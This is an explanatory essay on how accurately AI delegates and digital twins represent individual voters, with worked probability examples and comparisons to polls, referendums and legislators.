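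One of the students with a perfect score began by writing a paragraph about labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions from the delegate, she noticed it kept returning to those subjects, so she asked it for ten questions she would find really hard. It moved on to gun control and health care, subjects on which it had no information about her views. The other student with a perfect score answered only a few questions and told the delegate to push back on his answers. From time to time it summarised what it had learned for him to react to. Other students set out general rules with exceptions, or had the model write a statement of their values from the newsletters they read. Hall and colleagues think hard questions and debate are the most promising methods, but they want repeated tests.

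Ten votes are too few to tell a good delegate from a lucky one. A delegate that is right 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance ($0.8^{10}$) of getting all ten right. Even one that is right only 74 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance.

Hall and colleagues put the chance of two perfect scores from coin-flipping delegates at about 1 in 4,600. That figure is right for 22 delegates, and for thirty it would be about 1 in 2,450, but either way the delegates were not flipping coins. Some were probably better than others, because if all thirty had been right 62 percent of the time, two or more perfect scores would turn up in only about 3 percent of such classes. Suppose instead that ten delegates were right 80 percent of the time and the other twenty 53 percent, which also averages 62. Two or more perfect scores would then turn up in about 31 percent of classes, but it would largely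 be luck which of the ten good delegates got them. The other good delegates might have come from interviews quite different from those behind the perfect scores.

The 50 percent baseline is also too low if most of the students voted alike. Suppose 70 percent of the class took the same side on each proposal. A delegate that ignored its owner and always voted with the majority would match its owner 70 percent of the time on average, more often than the actual delegates did. Hall and colleagues don't report how the class divided. A more informative baseline would be how often the same model matches a student when it has no student's file, or has a classmate's.

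No one asked the students to vote a second time. Converse's interviewees often changed sides between interviews, so some of the 38 percent of mismatches may be votes that the students themselves would have cast differently the second time.

### Twins and their baselines

Researchers who build digital twins of survey respondents often correct for this inconsistency. They ask the person the same questions twice and divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own:

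$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{twin's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with herself}}$$

The best-known twins come from Joon Sung Park and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), for which 1,052 Americans each gave a two-hour interview. People often quote the twins as 85 percent accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is normalised against how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from interviews scored 0.83, compared with 0.74 for twins built only from demographic facts.

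Another set of twins draws on Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions. The twins' raw accuracy was 0.72 and their normalised accuracy was 0.88, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 0.82. Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, so 0.88 leaves more room for improvement than it seems to. Suppose a woman gives her settled view on yes-or-no questions 90 percent of the time and slips the other 10 percent. Two of her answers to the same question will agree 82 percent of the time, because she gives her settled view twice 81 percent of the time and slips twice 1 percent of the time. A delegate that knew her settled views would match her answers 90 percent of the time, for a normalised score of 1.10 (0.90 divided by 0.82).

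Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the same kind of twins a harder test. They invited people from Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin's prompt contained all of its owner's earlier answers. They compared the twins' answers with those of the same model given less information, and with random answers.

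| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the owner's. If the owner answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin misses by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. Twins given hundreds of their owners' answers, which took each person well over two hours to provide, scored about 1 point higher than a model given no information about the owner, and not significantly higher than one given 14 facts. Those facts included party and political ideology, so they were more informative on political questions than age and sex alone.

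Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers, and it can differ greatly from accuracy. Suppose four owners rate a proposal 3, 4, 4 and 5. Twins that all answer 4 have an accuracy of 0.92, but their answers don't distinguish between the owners. Twins that answer 5, 6, 6 and 7 have an accuracy of 0.67 but put the owners in the right order. The real twins' answers distinguished between people better than those of the demographic versions, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins stereotyped people and gave answers that were too rational.

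Results look somewhat better in tests confined to politics. Gudiño-Rosero compared his fine-tuned models with a rule that predicted Brazilians' choices from their political orientation alone, and the models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose policies from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71 percent of the time and every model at least 80 percent. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule could not do. Some of this advantage might come from learning which policies nearly everyone likes, which requires no knowledge of a particular volunteer.

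A delegate can also be given its owner's views and still misapply them. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German voters and had it recommend a party to each. Its recommendation matched an expert model's for just under 70 percent of them. The recommendations appeared to favour the far-right AfD and to neglect smaller parties such as the left-wing Die Linke.

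### Right about the public and wrong about the person

Much of the optimism about simulated voters comes from studies that test predictions about whole populations rather than individuals. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) defines individual accuracy as the share of people whose predicted vote matches the one they reported, and compares each group's total separately.

Delegates can match the total vote their owners would have cast and still misrepresent many of them individually. Suppose 60 of 100 owners support a bill and exactly 60 delegates vote yes. If the yes votes fall on delegates at random, only about 52 owners will have a delegate that voted as they wanted, 36 who supported the bill and 16 who didn't. An opinion pollster might not mind, but an owner whose delegate voted the wrong way would. A stranger's delegate making the opposite mistake corrects the total, but that doesn't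 help her if her delegate also speaks or bargains for her.

Even the population results can make models look more accurate than they are. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' predictions for demographic groups with a simple rule that gave every group the survey's overall average. The rule did at least as well in 157 of 164 comparisons. The models' median accuracy was 0.83, but their median score for reproducing the differences between groups was 0.06, so they had mostly learned the overall average. Earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), found the same pattern. Simulated averages could match a real population's, but the answers varied too little, and nearly half of the statistical relationships in the simulated data differed significantly from those among real people.

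Even when most delegates vote as their owners would, the overall result can be wrong. Suppose 52 of 100 owners support a bill and 90 of the delegates vote correctly. If all ten mistakes turn a yes into a no, the bill gets only 42 votes. Independent mistakes would partly cancel out, so the total would usually stay close to 52. But delegates built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, which could decide a close vote.

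### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues looked for signs of such a shared slant on Habermolt, the platform where agents join discussions for their users. They used software to turn each opinion into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with 1 as the maximum. The 766 opinions that agents wrote from memory, without the user present, had an average similarity of 0.745. The 33 that agents wrote after interviewing the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

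The cause was probably not a quirk of one model. Some users run their own agents outside the platform, presumably on a variety of models, and those agents' 107 opinions scored 0.747. Agents with longer user profiles wrote opinions slightly more, not less, like everyone else's (a correlation of +0.15).

Similarity is only indirect evidence of error. If the users of a platform largely agree about AI safety, accurate agents should write similar opinions, while agents that chose their positions at random would write very different ones and represent nobody. The measure may also rate opinions as similar because they share phrasing, such as that opening, even when their positions differ. Users who sit through an interview on a topic may simply hold stronger and more unusual views about it, which matters a good deal with only 33 opinions. Low and colleagues accept that diversity is an imperfect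 proxy for accuracy. To measure accuracy directly, they would need users to write down their positions before seeing what their agents had written.

### The pull of the model's prior

Low and colleagues suspect that when an agent writes from memory, the model's prior shows through, meaning the assumptions behind its default stance. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe this pull with a weighted average. If an owner's true view is $\theta$ and the model's prior is $\mu$, the view that the delegate learns is, on average,

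$$\mathbb{E}[\theta'] = \lambda\theta + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0, where the delegate knows nothing about its owner, to 1, where it represents her exactly.

Suppose political views run from −10 to 10, the delegate's prior is −2, and the weight $\lambda$ on the owner's view is 0.7. An owner at 8 gets a delegate at 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5.0, which is 3 points off. An owner at 0 gets a delegate at −0.6, which is 0.6 off. An owner at −2 gets a perfectly accurate delegate, and would even if it learned nothing about her. The error is always $(1-\lambda)$ times the owner's distance from the prior, so the people with the most unusual views get the least accurate delegates.

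Whether an error changes a vote depends on the options. If the choice is between policies at 4 and 8, the owner at 8 wants the policy at 8, but her delegate at 5.0 will pick the one at 4. On a bill that everyone above zero supports, the same delegate votes correctly, but the delegate of an owner at 0.5 sits at −0.25 and wrongly votes no. A prior can therefore do as much damage to people with mild opinions as to people with extreme ones, if the mild opinions fall just on the other side of the cutoff from the prior.

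The available evidence fits the model fairly well. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a language model predicted the average opinions of moderates best and did worse towards either end of the political spectrum. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when language models answered a personality questionnaire on behalf of individual Facebook users. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait and often gave people at the ends scores close to the middle.

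Leaning towards the average is reasonable when a delegate has little information about its owner, because it keeps the average error smallest. A careful human representative would do the same. A prior that differs from the owners' average is harder to defend, because it shifts the whole represented electorate towards the model. If the owners in the example average 0, their delegates will average −0.6.

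Chen and colleagues also let owners decide how much to reveal. Revealing more raises the weight but takes time, and they assume that revealing everything would take infinite time, so nobody does. Owners far from the prior reveal more because they have more to gain. When two owners share a decision and lie on opposite sides of the prior, each has a reason to reveal more to stop the other's delegate from pulling the result away. When they lie on the same side, one can save time by revealing less and relying on the other.

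A simplified version with a single owner shows how this changes things for unusual people. Let $d$ be her distance from the prior. Using the cost function from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples, she chooses the weight that minimises

$$d^2(1-\lambda)^2 - \ln(1-\lambda)$$

where the first term is the squared error and the second is the cost of revealing information. For any owner more than about 0.71 from the prior, the best choice is $1-\lambda = 1/(d\sqrt{2})$. Multiplying by $d$ gives the remaining error, which is about 0.71 however unusual she is. An owner 10 points from the prior will choose a weight of 0.93, and one 2 points away will choose 0.65. They end up equally well represented, but the first has paid about two and a half times as much in effort.

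If telling a delegate more makes it more accurate, people with unusual views can get one as accurate as everyone else's by spending more time explaining their views. Otherwise, their delegates will remain less accurate.

### Whether telling it more helps

Giving a model more information about a person seems to help very little. Longer profiles did not increase distinctiveness on Habermolt, and in Peng and colleagues' studies over 500 answers were hardly more useful than 14 facts. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving models a person's Facebook posts did not consistently improve their answers, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce the error. This is discouraging for Hidalgo's twin, which would learn partly from social media. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are old, and newer ones may interpret such material better. But when the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's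 actual trait scores instead of posts, it gave fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in inferring a person's traits from what she writes.

Choosing the right information improves accuracy more. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used a method that learned which of the earlier answers from people in Twin-2K-500 were relevant to which new questions, rather than putting the full survey transcript in the prompt. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent in one wave of the survey and from 55.8 to 62.6 percent in the other. Jarrett and colleagues likewise found that a person's opinions and criticisms on other questions helped their models much more than demographic details did.

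These results suggest that a delegate facing a bill on water policy would gain more from its owner's answers to three questions about water than from another hundred pages about its owner. This may be why topic interviews worked on Habermolt. But the owner then has to answer questions about every subject.

### Whether the owner would notice

The 746 participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment generally agreed that their agents represented their opinions accurately and did not say anything they would not have said. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) gives a reason for caution about such ratings. Fell helped 12 people in the United Kingdom build agents to represent their views on home energy, using GPT-5. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, tried the agent on three scenarios, and refined it where it disagreed with them. The participants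 and their agents then separately answered questions about new scenarios.

Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. On the new scenarios, agreement between agents and their owners ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The agents were more alike than the participants, gave strong answers more often, and never chose the neutral option. They did best where participants agreed with one another, where an agent needs to know least about its owner. Because there were only 12 participants and few had thought about the subject, the exact numbers matter less than the gap between how well the agents seemed to represent their owners and how well they did.

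One reason is that participants had judged their agents mainly on scenarios where they had already corrected the agents' mistakes. Fell also points to the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a general description as a personal one, which makes horoscopes convincing. A few participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds.

Corrections could also go too far. One participant opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, and Fell added this to the agent's description. When a similar tariff came up later, the participant was neutral, but the agent opposed it, citing the participant's preference for other kinds of help.

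The agents' shared bias was the hardest problem for any participant to notice. In one scenario, the proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides, it was the agent that supported the proposal. The owners usually objected because they might need their cars. Each owner saw only her own agent, so none of them could have known that the other agents were making the same mistake.

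## The gap between what voters say and how they vote

Researchers usually test an AI delegate by comparing its answers with its owner's. If the owner tells an interviewer one thing but votes another way, her delegate could pass every such test and still cast votes she would not have cast. How often this would happen depends on how much people's stated preferences differ from their votes. Economists and political scientists have measured this difference by comparing survey answers with referendum results.

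### What Swiss voters told pollsters

Citizens of most democracies rarely vote on policies, so there is little data for comparing what they say about a policy with how they vote on it. Swiss citizens vote on national policies several times a year. After each voting day, pollsters telephone about 1,000 eligible voters, usually within two or three weeks, and ask how they voted. Funk (2016), in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*, compared these answers with the official results of 184 votes held between 1987 and 2007.

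The share of people who reported voting yes differed from the real share by an average of 4.7 percentage points, ignoring direction. The signed average was only +1.75 points because overstatements and understatements partly cancelled out. Some of the gap is sampling error. About 536 people per vote disclosed how they had voted, and a random sample of that size would miss the true figure by about 1.7 points on average even if everyone told the truth. But the gap was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 60 of the 184 votes, compared with about nine expected by chance alone.

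The largest gap was on a law to improve conditions for working mothers. In the survey, 72 percent said they had voted for it, but only 55 percent of voters had. The table shows the average gap for some of the subjects Funk examined. A plus sign means that more people reported a yes vote than cast one.

| Aim of the measure | Number of votes | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Make immigration easier | 3 | +12.2 |
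| Rights for homosexual couples, sexual rights for teenagers | 2 | +8.5 |
| Closer ties with other countries | 9 | +5.6 |
| Limit nuclear power | 4 | +5.2 |
| Protect the environment | 23 | +3.6 |
| Extend direct democracy | 5 | +2.2 |
| Liberalise health policy | 5 | +0.9 |
| Restrict immigration | 8 | −5.1 |

The figures for direct democracy, health, the retirement age and the federal budget are too small to distinguish from zero, and some of the larger figures rest on only two or three votes. Still, the errors tended to favor the main left-wing party's position. Respondents overstated support by 3.2 points for measures the party had backed and understated it by 1.7 points for measures the party had opposed.

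The pollsters in Funk's study asked people about a vote they had already cast, so a change of mind can't explain why the polls differed from the results, as it might for a poll taken before an election. Two main explanations remain. People who voted a certain way may have been less willing to talk to pollsters, since at most 48 percent of those contacted took part. Or people who did take part may have misreported their votes.

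The difference between these explanations matters a great deal for an AI delegate, though Funk thought it mattered little for policy because researchers can't do much about either. Suppose 550 of 1,000 voters support a bill and a survey puts support at 60 percent. That could happen if 275 of the supporters answered the phone but only 183 of the 450 opponents did, and everybody told the truth. A delegate trained on any respondent's answers would then be accurate, and if all 1,000 voters trained one, the gap would disappear. But the survey would also show 60 percent if all 1,000 voters took part and 50 of the opponents said they had voted yes. Delegates trained on those 50 people's answers would vote the wrong way.

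Some evidence suggests that people misreported their votes. The lean towards left-wing positions shrank to about 3 points when Funk adjusted the samples to match the population's age, religion and education. It was also about 5 points larger on votes that respondents considered important for the country, where an unpopular opinion might be more embarrassing to admit. When Funk compared only votes held on the same day, so that the same people were answering, the estimate was similar but no longer statistically significant.

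Respondents also tended to report having voted with the winners. Funk compared each person's answers across several measures that their favourite party had opposed. People were 24 percentage points more likely to say they had voted yes if the measure had passed. Much of that difference could be genuine, since a measure passes because many people vote for it. Among measures that finished between 45 and 55 percent, the difference was 14 points, with a standard error of 6. Overall support for two such measures can't differ by more than 10 points and usually differs by less, so some people probably claimed falsely to have voted with the winners, though the estimate is too imprecise to show how many.

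### Ballot measures in the United States

American pollsters usually ask about a ballot measure before the vote, which leaves more room for error. The political scientist Dan Hopkins, writing in The American Prospect, examined 438 survey questions about state ballot measures from 2003 to 2010 and found an average error of 7.8 points. The most predictable errors were on socially sensitive subjects. Relative to measures on other issues, bans on same-sex marriage outperformed their polls by 8.3 points. Polls also understated support for restricting immigration and for expanding access to marijuana. Hopkins thought people were reluctant to seem homophobic, anti-immigrant or pro-marijuana.

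In *Findings from a Decade of Polling on Ballot Measures*, Egan (2010) tested whether embarrassment explained the polling errors in 167 surveys about same-sex marriage and domestic partnerships, and found no evidence that it did. If embarrassment had caused the errors, they should have been larger in states with more openly gay residents, grown as the country became more tolerant, and been smaller when a recorded voice asked the questions and people answered on a keypad. Egan found none of these patterns. The errors were also no larger in states where people knew less about politics, which counts against the idea that voters had mixed up yes and no. These tests are indirect, and the number of openly gay residents is a crude measure of what people feel able to say, but the results make concealment a less convincing explanation.

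Egan also found that the polls were about right on the share of people voting against a ban but underestimated the share voting for one by about 7 points. Suppose a poll finds 46 percent for a ban, 47 percent against and 7 percent undecided, and the ban then passes by 53 to 47. It would look as if every undecided voter had voted yes. If so, an AI delegate that recorded "don't know" as a neutral answer would have been wrong about all of them.

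Embarrassment also doesn't easily explain why popular proposals on both the left and the right get less support at the ballot box than in polls. Jonathan Robinson of Catalist, a voter-data firm, and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared about 200 ballot measures with poll-based estimates of state opinion. In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022), Robinson reported a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7. Popular conservative proposals, such as requiring parental consent for abortion, lost support at the ballot box too, although Robinson had expected polls to exaggerate support for liberal proposals, as he had seen with gun control. *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (Morris 2021) adds that unpopular proposals did better than expected and that the polls had no overall lean to either side.

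Imperfect measurement would produce some of this gap by itself. If polls and results are equally spread out and their correlation is 0.65, a proposal that polls 20 points above the average poll should finish about 13 points above the average result. Some proposals poll well because the poll happened to overstate their support, and sponsors of ballot measures tend to choose proposals that poll well. About nine in ten of the measures had majority support in the polling estimates.

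### Why support for background checks fell by 35 points

Measurement error of that size cannot explain the result of a 2016 ballot measure in Nevada. Robinson and his co-authors estimated that 86 percent of Nevadans supported background checks for all gun sales, but the measure to require them got 50.4 percent of the vote. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this gap, which could have several causes.

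The poll and ballot questions were slightly different. The poll question was about background checks on all sales, including at gun shows and over the internet. The ballot question was whether to amend chapter 202 of the state's statutes so that, with some exceptions, nobody could sell or transfer a gun to another person until a licensed dealer had run a check. A gun owner could favour background checks in general and still object to visiting a dealer before giving a friend an old rifle. Another voter might have liked the law but been put off by the legal language.

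Campaigns may also change minds. Opponents publicise a proposal's drawbacks, and voters learn which side each party is on. Robinson mentioned an analysis of a gun measure in Maine which found that the results followed the presidential vote more closely than the congressional vote did, as one would expect if voters had come to see the measure as partisan. But he doubted that money explained the Nevada result, because supporters of gun control run well-funded campaigns. Campaigns don't always change minds, though. Egan found that voting intentions on same-sex marriage hardly moved in the months before an election.

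Finally, people may become more cautious when they have to change the law themselves. In *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?*, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides tested this by varying the wording of survey questions. In 2020 they asked some respondents whether they would support a government-run healthcare system, and others whether they would support "changing from the current system" to one. In 2022, with about 6,000 respondents, they compared ordinary survey wording with wording that stressed the change and with the language of an actual ballot measure, on topics including marijuana, background checks and parental consent for abortion. They concluded that caution about change explained some of the gap but not all of it, and that the effect did not always go in the expected direction. Robinson told Grossmann that the people who switched had mostly been unsure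 or only weakly in favour, and that the official ballot language sometimes had as large an effect as stressing the change.

Another possible explanation, raised by Morris, is that polls sample all adults but only some of them vote. Adults as a whole are a little more liberal than voters, which could help explain why gun control does worse when people vote on it than in polls, but it can't explain why popular conservative proposals also lose support.

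Whether a delegate should follow its owner's answer or her vote depends on which of these causes made them differ. Her vote is the better guide if the campaign taught her something true about the law, but her earlier answer is better if she voted no because she couldn't understand the question. Caution about change is harder to classify. An owner may like the idea of public healthcare and still not trust her government to introduce it, in which case her caution is one of her political views. A delegate that knew only her general opinions would ignore that caution. A legislature of such delegates would probably pass more reforms, both liberal and conservative, than their owners would.

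### Legislators judged by referendum

Referendums also allow a more direct test of legislators than the residual method, which has to estimate constituents' wishes from facts such as their income. When a legislature and the public vote on the same law, researchers can check whether each member voted the same way as most voters in her district.

*When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compares 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten American states with their districts' votes on the same laws. Opponents had gathered enough signatures to force a referendum on each law. The legislators had voted with the majority in their districts 66 percent of the time. When a legislator's ideology conflicted with the majority's position, she followed her ideology 72 percent of the time. Legislators in competitive seats agreed with their districts no more often than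 those in safe seats, nor did legislators who could run again agree more often than those in their final permitted term.

This supports Lott's view that voters get faithful legislators mainly by electing people who agree with them, but it also suggests that doing so is not very reliable. Bender and Lott estimated the typical deviation at a point or two on a voting index, but legislators went against their districts on a third of votes by Matsusaka's measure. The share for all laws is probably lower, because people are more likely to challenge a law the public dislikes.

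Agreement was higher in California, where legislators sided with the majority of voters in their district 76 percent of the time. This figure comes from *Does Less Income Mean Less Representation?* (Brunner, Ross and Washington, 2011), which covers 77 proposals that both legislators and the public voted on between 1991 and 2008. Many of these proposals were bonds or constitutional amendments, which need two thirds of the legislature to reach the ballot, so the sample contains more measures with broad support than Matsusaka's does.

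Brunner and colleagues found little difference overall in how well legislators served rich and poor voters, mainly because rich and poor neighbourhoods usually wanted the same thing. Democrats voted with the poorest third of neighbourhoods 79 percent of the time and with the richest third 74 percent. Republicans voted with the richest third 77 percent of the time and with the poorest third 74 percent. Party explained most of these differences. Democratic legislators were nine points more likely to vote with the most Democratic neighbourhoods in their district than with the least Democratic ones. The voters with the most to gain from a delegate of their own may therefore be those whose representative belongs to the other party.

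Because laws passed by Switzerland's national parliament often go to a referendum, the economists Marco Portmann, David Stadelmann and Reiner Eichenberger could match members' recorded votes with the results in their cantons, the regions that serve as electoral districts. They used the data to study whether the number of members a district elects affects how far those members depart from its majority. *District magnitude and representation of the majority's preferences* replicated their central result but questioned whether the effect runs in a single direction. *Quantifying Parliamentary Representation of Constituents' Preferences with Quasi-Experimental Data* (2011), a related study of 102 proposals from 1996 to 2008, estimated that support in a member's district raised her chance of voting for a proposal by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 100 if every member had always followed her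 district.

Swiss members may still have voted with their districts most of the time. Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, explains that researchers use two measures that have no necessary connection. Congruence is how often legislators vote with the majority of their constituents, and responsiveness is how strongly their votes vary with constituents' opinions. Suppose support for a bill ranges from 52 to 70 percent across ten districts. If all ten members vote yes, congruence is perfect, but there is no responsiveness because the votes don't vary with support. If only the members from districts with more than 60 percent support vote yes, the votes are responsive, but the other members have voted against their majorities. When researchers test digital twins, accuracy can likewise be high while correlation is low, or the reverse.

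The difference between polls and ballots also makes legislators look worse in these tests. Suppose 60 percent of a legislator's constituents support a bill when she votes for it, but support falls to 48 percent during the referendum campaign. Researchers will count her vote as a failure to represent her district, although she did what her constituents wanted at the time. In California, the public typically voted about six months after the legislature.

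Even a legislator who does well by this standard will often vote against an individual constituent. Suppose every district splits 60 to 40 and a legislator sides with the majority 66 percent of the time. Her chance of voting as a randomly chosen constituent would is

$$0.66 \times 0.60 + 0.34 \times 0.40 = 0.53$$

A legislator who votes with her district's majority 76 percent of the time, as in California, would still match a random constituent on only 55 percent of votes. The delegates of Hall's students at Stanford matched them on 62 percent of votes on shareholder proposals. The comparison is rough because the votes were of different kinds, but it suggests that a fairly poor delegate could match its owner more often than her legislator does. Most of that advantage would come from the times the legislator votes against her district's majority, because one who always followed the majority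 would match a random constituent 60 percent of the time.

### Training on what the owner says

A delegate trained only on its owner's statements will reproduce any misreporting in those statements. Suppose 48 percent of owners really want a measure to make immigration easier, but 53 percent say they do. If the delegates faithfully follow what owners said, the measure passes. Misreporting can also defeat a measure that most owners support. If 52 percent want to restrict immigration but only 47 percent admit it, the delegates will vote the restriction down.

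A gap of 5 points can reverse a result only when real support is within 5 points of 50%. On most Swiss votes, Funk found no significant gap. But the gaps were largest on subjects such as immigration, where a wrong result might most damage people's trust in their delegates.

Officials who knew the usual gap for a subject could subtract it from the total. In the first immigration example, they would reduce 53 percent to 48 and get the right result. This would correct only the total and leave the individual delegates as wrong as before. The correction would also be hard to calculate, because the Swiss gaps varied by place as well as subject and were about 2 points larger in German-speaking cantons than elsewhere. Few voters would trust an official who changed the count on the grounds that some of them must have been lying.

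### Training on how the owner votes

Training the delegate on its owner's votes instead would still mean relying on what she says, because ballots in public elections are secret. The Swiss pollsters also had only voters' own reports. An owner who falsely told them that she had supported the law for working mothers might well tell her delegate the same thing, and collecting more such reports won't remove the bias.

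Votes are also scarce. Switzerland holds more referendums than any other country, yet the 184 votes there took place over 21 years, or about nine a year, and turnout averaged 42 percent. A citizen who voted at that rate would add fewer than four examples a year to her delegate's training data. Most Americans would add far fewer, and voters in many countries would add almost none.

Companies and DAOs have better records of individual votes than public elections do. A broker or the company's registrar may know how an investor voted her shares, and many DAOs record each member's votes on a public blockchain. These records are accurate, but a member who knows that everyone can see her vote may go along with the majority or the founders, a problem that secret ballots avoid. An investor may also vote quite differently on a company's climate policy than on a carbon tax, so her shareholder votes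 might be a poor guide to her politics.

### Votes that cost almost nothing

A single voter's choice hardly ever changes the result of a referendum. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that people therefore often vote to express something, much as they cheer for a football team without expecting to affect the score. Their argument challenges one of Matsusaka's reasons for preferring referendum results to polls, which is that votes show people's true preferences because they have consequences.

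Let $q$ be the chance that a voter's ballot decides the result, $B$ what a yes result would be worth to her, and $E$ the satisfaction she gets from voting yes rather than no. She votes yes if

$$qB + E > 0$$

Suppose a fuel tax would cost a woman £600 a year, and she would pay £1 for the satisfaction of voting for the environment. If her chance of deciding the result is 1 in 100,000, a yes vote costs her an expected 0.6 pence and gives her £1 of satisfaction, so she votes yes. If the decision were hers alone, she would vote no, as she would whenever her chance of deciding the result was above 1 in 600.

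An AI delegate that copies a voter's choice in a national referendum on a tax will do what she would have done. It could go wrong if it copied that choice where her decision carries more weight, such as in a negotiation over the tax or in a DAO where she holds a tenth of the tokens, because her voting record was formed when voting yes had almost no consequence for her.

She might vote for the tax because she sincerely thinks it right and finds it easier to act on principle when doing so costs her little, so the theory doesn't show that the £600 is her real preference and the £1 is a pose. A delegate that voted no to save her money would be acting on a particular view of what is good for her, as a trustee does, and not simply reading her votes more accurately. Expressive voting also makes secret ballots and surveys look more alike than economists usually assume, because an individual's answer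 has almost no effect on policy in either case. The difference is that in a survey the voter is talking to a stranger.

### Why choices alone can't separate aims from mistakes

Even a complete and accurate record of an owner's votes would not show what she wanted. Suppose she has voted against every proposed school tax. She may want lower taxes. She may want better-funded schools but keep misunderstanding the ballot. Or she may have no view and always tick the lower box, which happens to be marked no. All three explanations fit her record, and if they continue to predict the same votes, adding more votes will not show which is correct.

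Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They described a person's behaviour, $\pi$, as the product of her aims, $R$, and a planner, $p$, which stands for the way she turns aims into actions, including any biases and mistakes:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, $\pi$, and any aims could produce that behaviour if paired with the right planner. For example, if a competent planner with aims $R$ explains what she does, a planner with aims $-R$ that always does the opposite of what would serve them explains it equally well.

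Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help, because absurd explanations can be about as simple as the simplest one available. Two short ones are that a person wants exactly what she does, and that she wants nothing and just behaves this way. A realistic account of human aims and errors is much longer. They concluded that an observer has to make assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong, and cannot derive those assumptions from behaviour alone.

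The argument also applies to interviews, since talking is behaviour too. Learning from what the owner says requires assuming that she usually means it. People make assumptions like this all the time and are mostly right, so the result is no reason to give up on learning what voters want. But the choice of assumptions affects what the delegate does. Suppose an owner says she supports background checks and then votes against them. Given the same data, a delegate built to treat surprising votes as mistakes will support the next such law, while one built to treat statements as politeness will oppose it. Unless the owner has a say, the provider chooses which one she gets.

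### Better questions and a final say for the owner

Private interviews could reduce concealment, because an owner may admit to software what she would not tell a stranger on the phone. The evidence for this is weak. Recorded voices did no better than human interviewers in Egan's comparison, although that may only mean embarrassment did not cause those errors. The interviews must also be truly private, because an owner who suspects that the provider or her husband can read the delegate's notes has the same reason as before to give a respectable answer.

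Survey researchers can also make people feel safe by using randomised response, in which each person privately tosses a coin and answers yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If 70 percent of a large group say yes, about 50 points come from heads and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so real support is about 40 percent. A yes doesn't reveal what an individual thinks, but a no does, so researchers need to word the question to make yes the embarrassing answer. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, checked this and two other indirect methods against the result of a 2011 anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi. According to PoliSciData, all three came closer to the official result than direct questions did. Randomised response is a poor way to train a delegate, because the delegate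 needs to know whether its owner's yes was sincere, and the coin hides that. It could still help officials find out whether a population of delegates was leaning the wrong way.

Better questions would address some of the other causes. A delegate could show its owner an actual bill on background checks in plain language, explain what would change, give the best arguments on each side and ask for a practice vote, instead of just asking whether she supports them. This would be closer to a real ballot and would produce as many examples as she had patience for. The delegate could also ask whether she would vote the same way if the decision were entirely hers, to find out whether she would still support the fuel tax at a cost of £600. Her answers would still be statements rather than real votes, and she would not have lived through a campaign.

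Practice votes would also let the delegate look for conflicts between its owner's opinions and her votes. Suppose it predicts her position on 100 bills from her general opinions, then again from her practice votes, and the predictions differ on 12. It could ask her about only those 12. Often she may have a simple explanation. She might support a higher fuel tax but have voted against the last one because it offered nothing to people without a bus service, in which case both her opinion and her vote were accurate. That explanation would teach the delegate more than her opinion or her vote alone. But she might defend whichever position sounds better, particularly if the delegate's question implies that she has been inconsistent.

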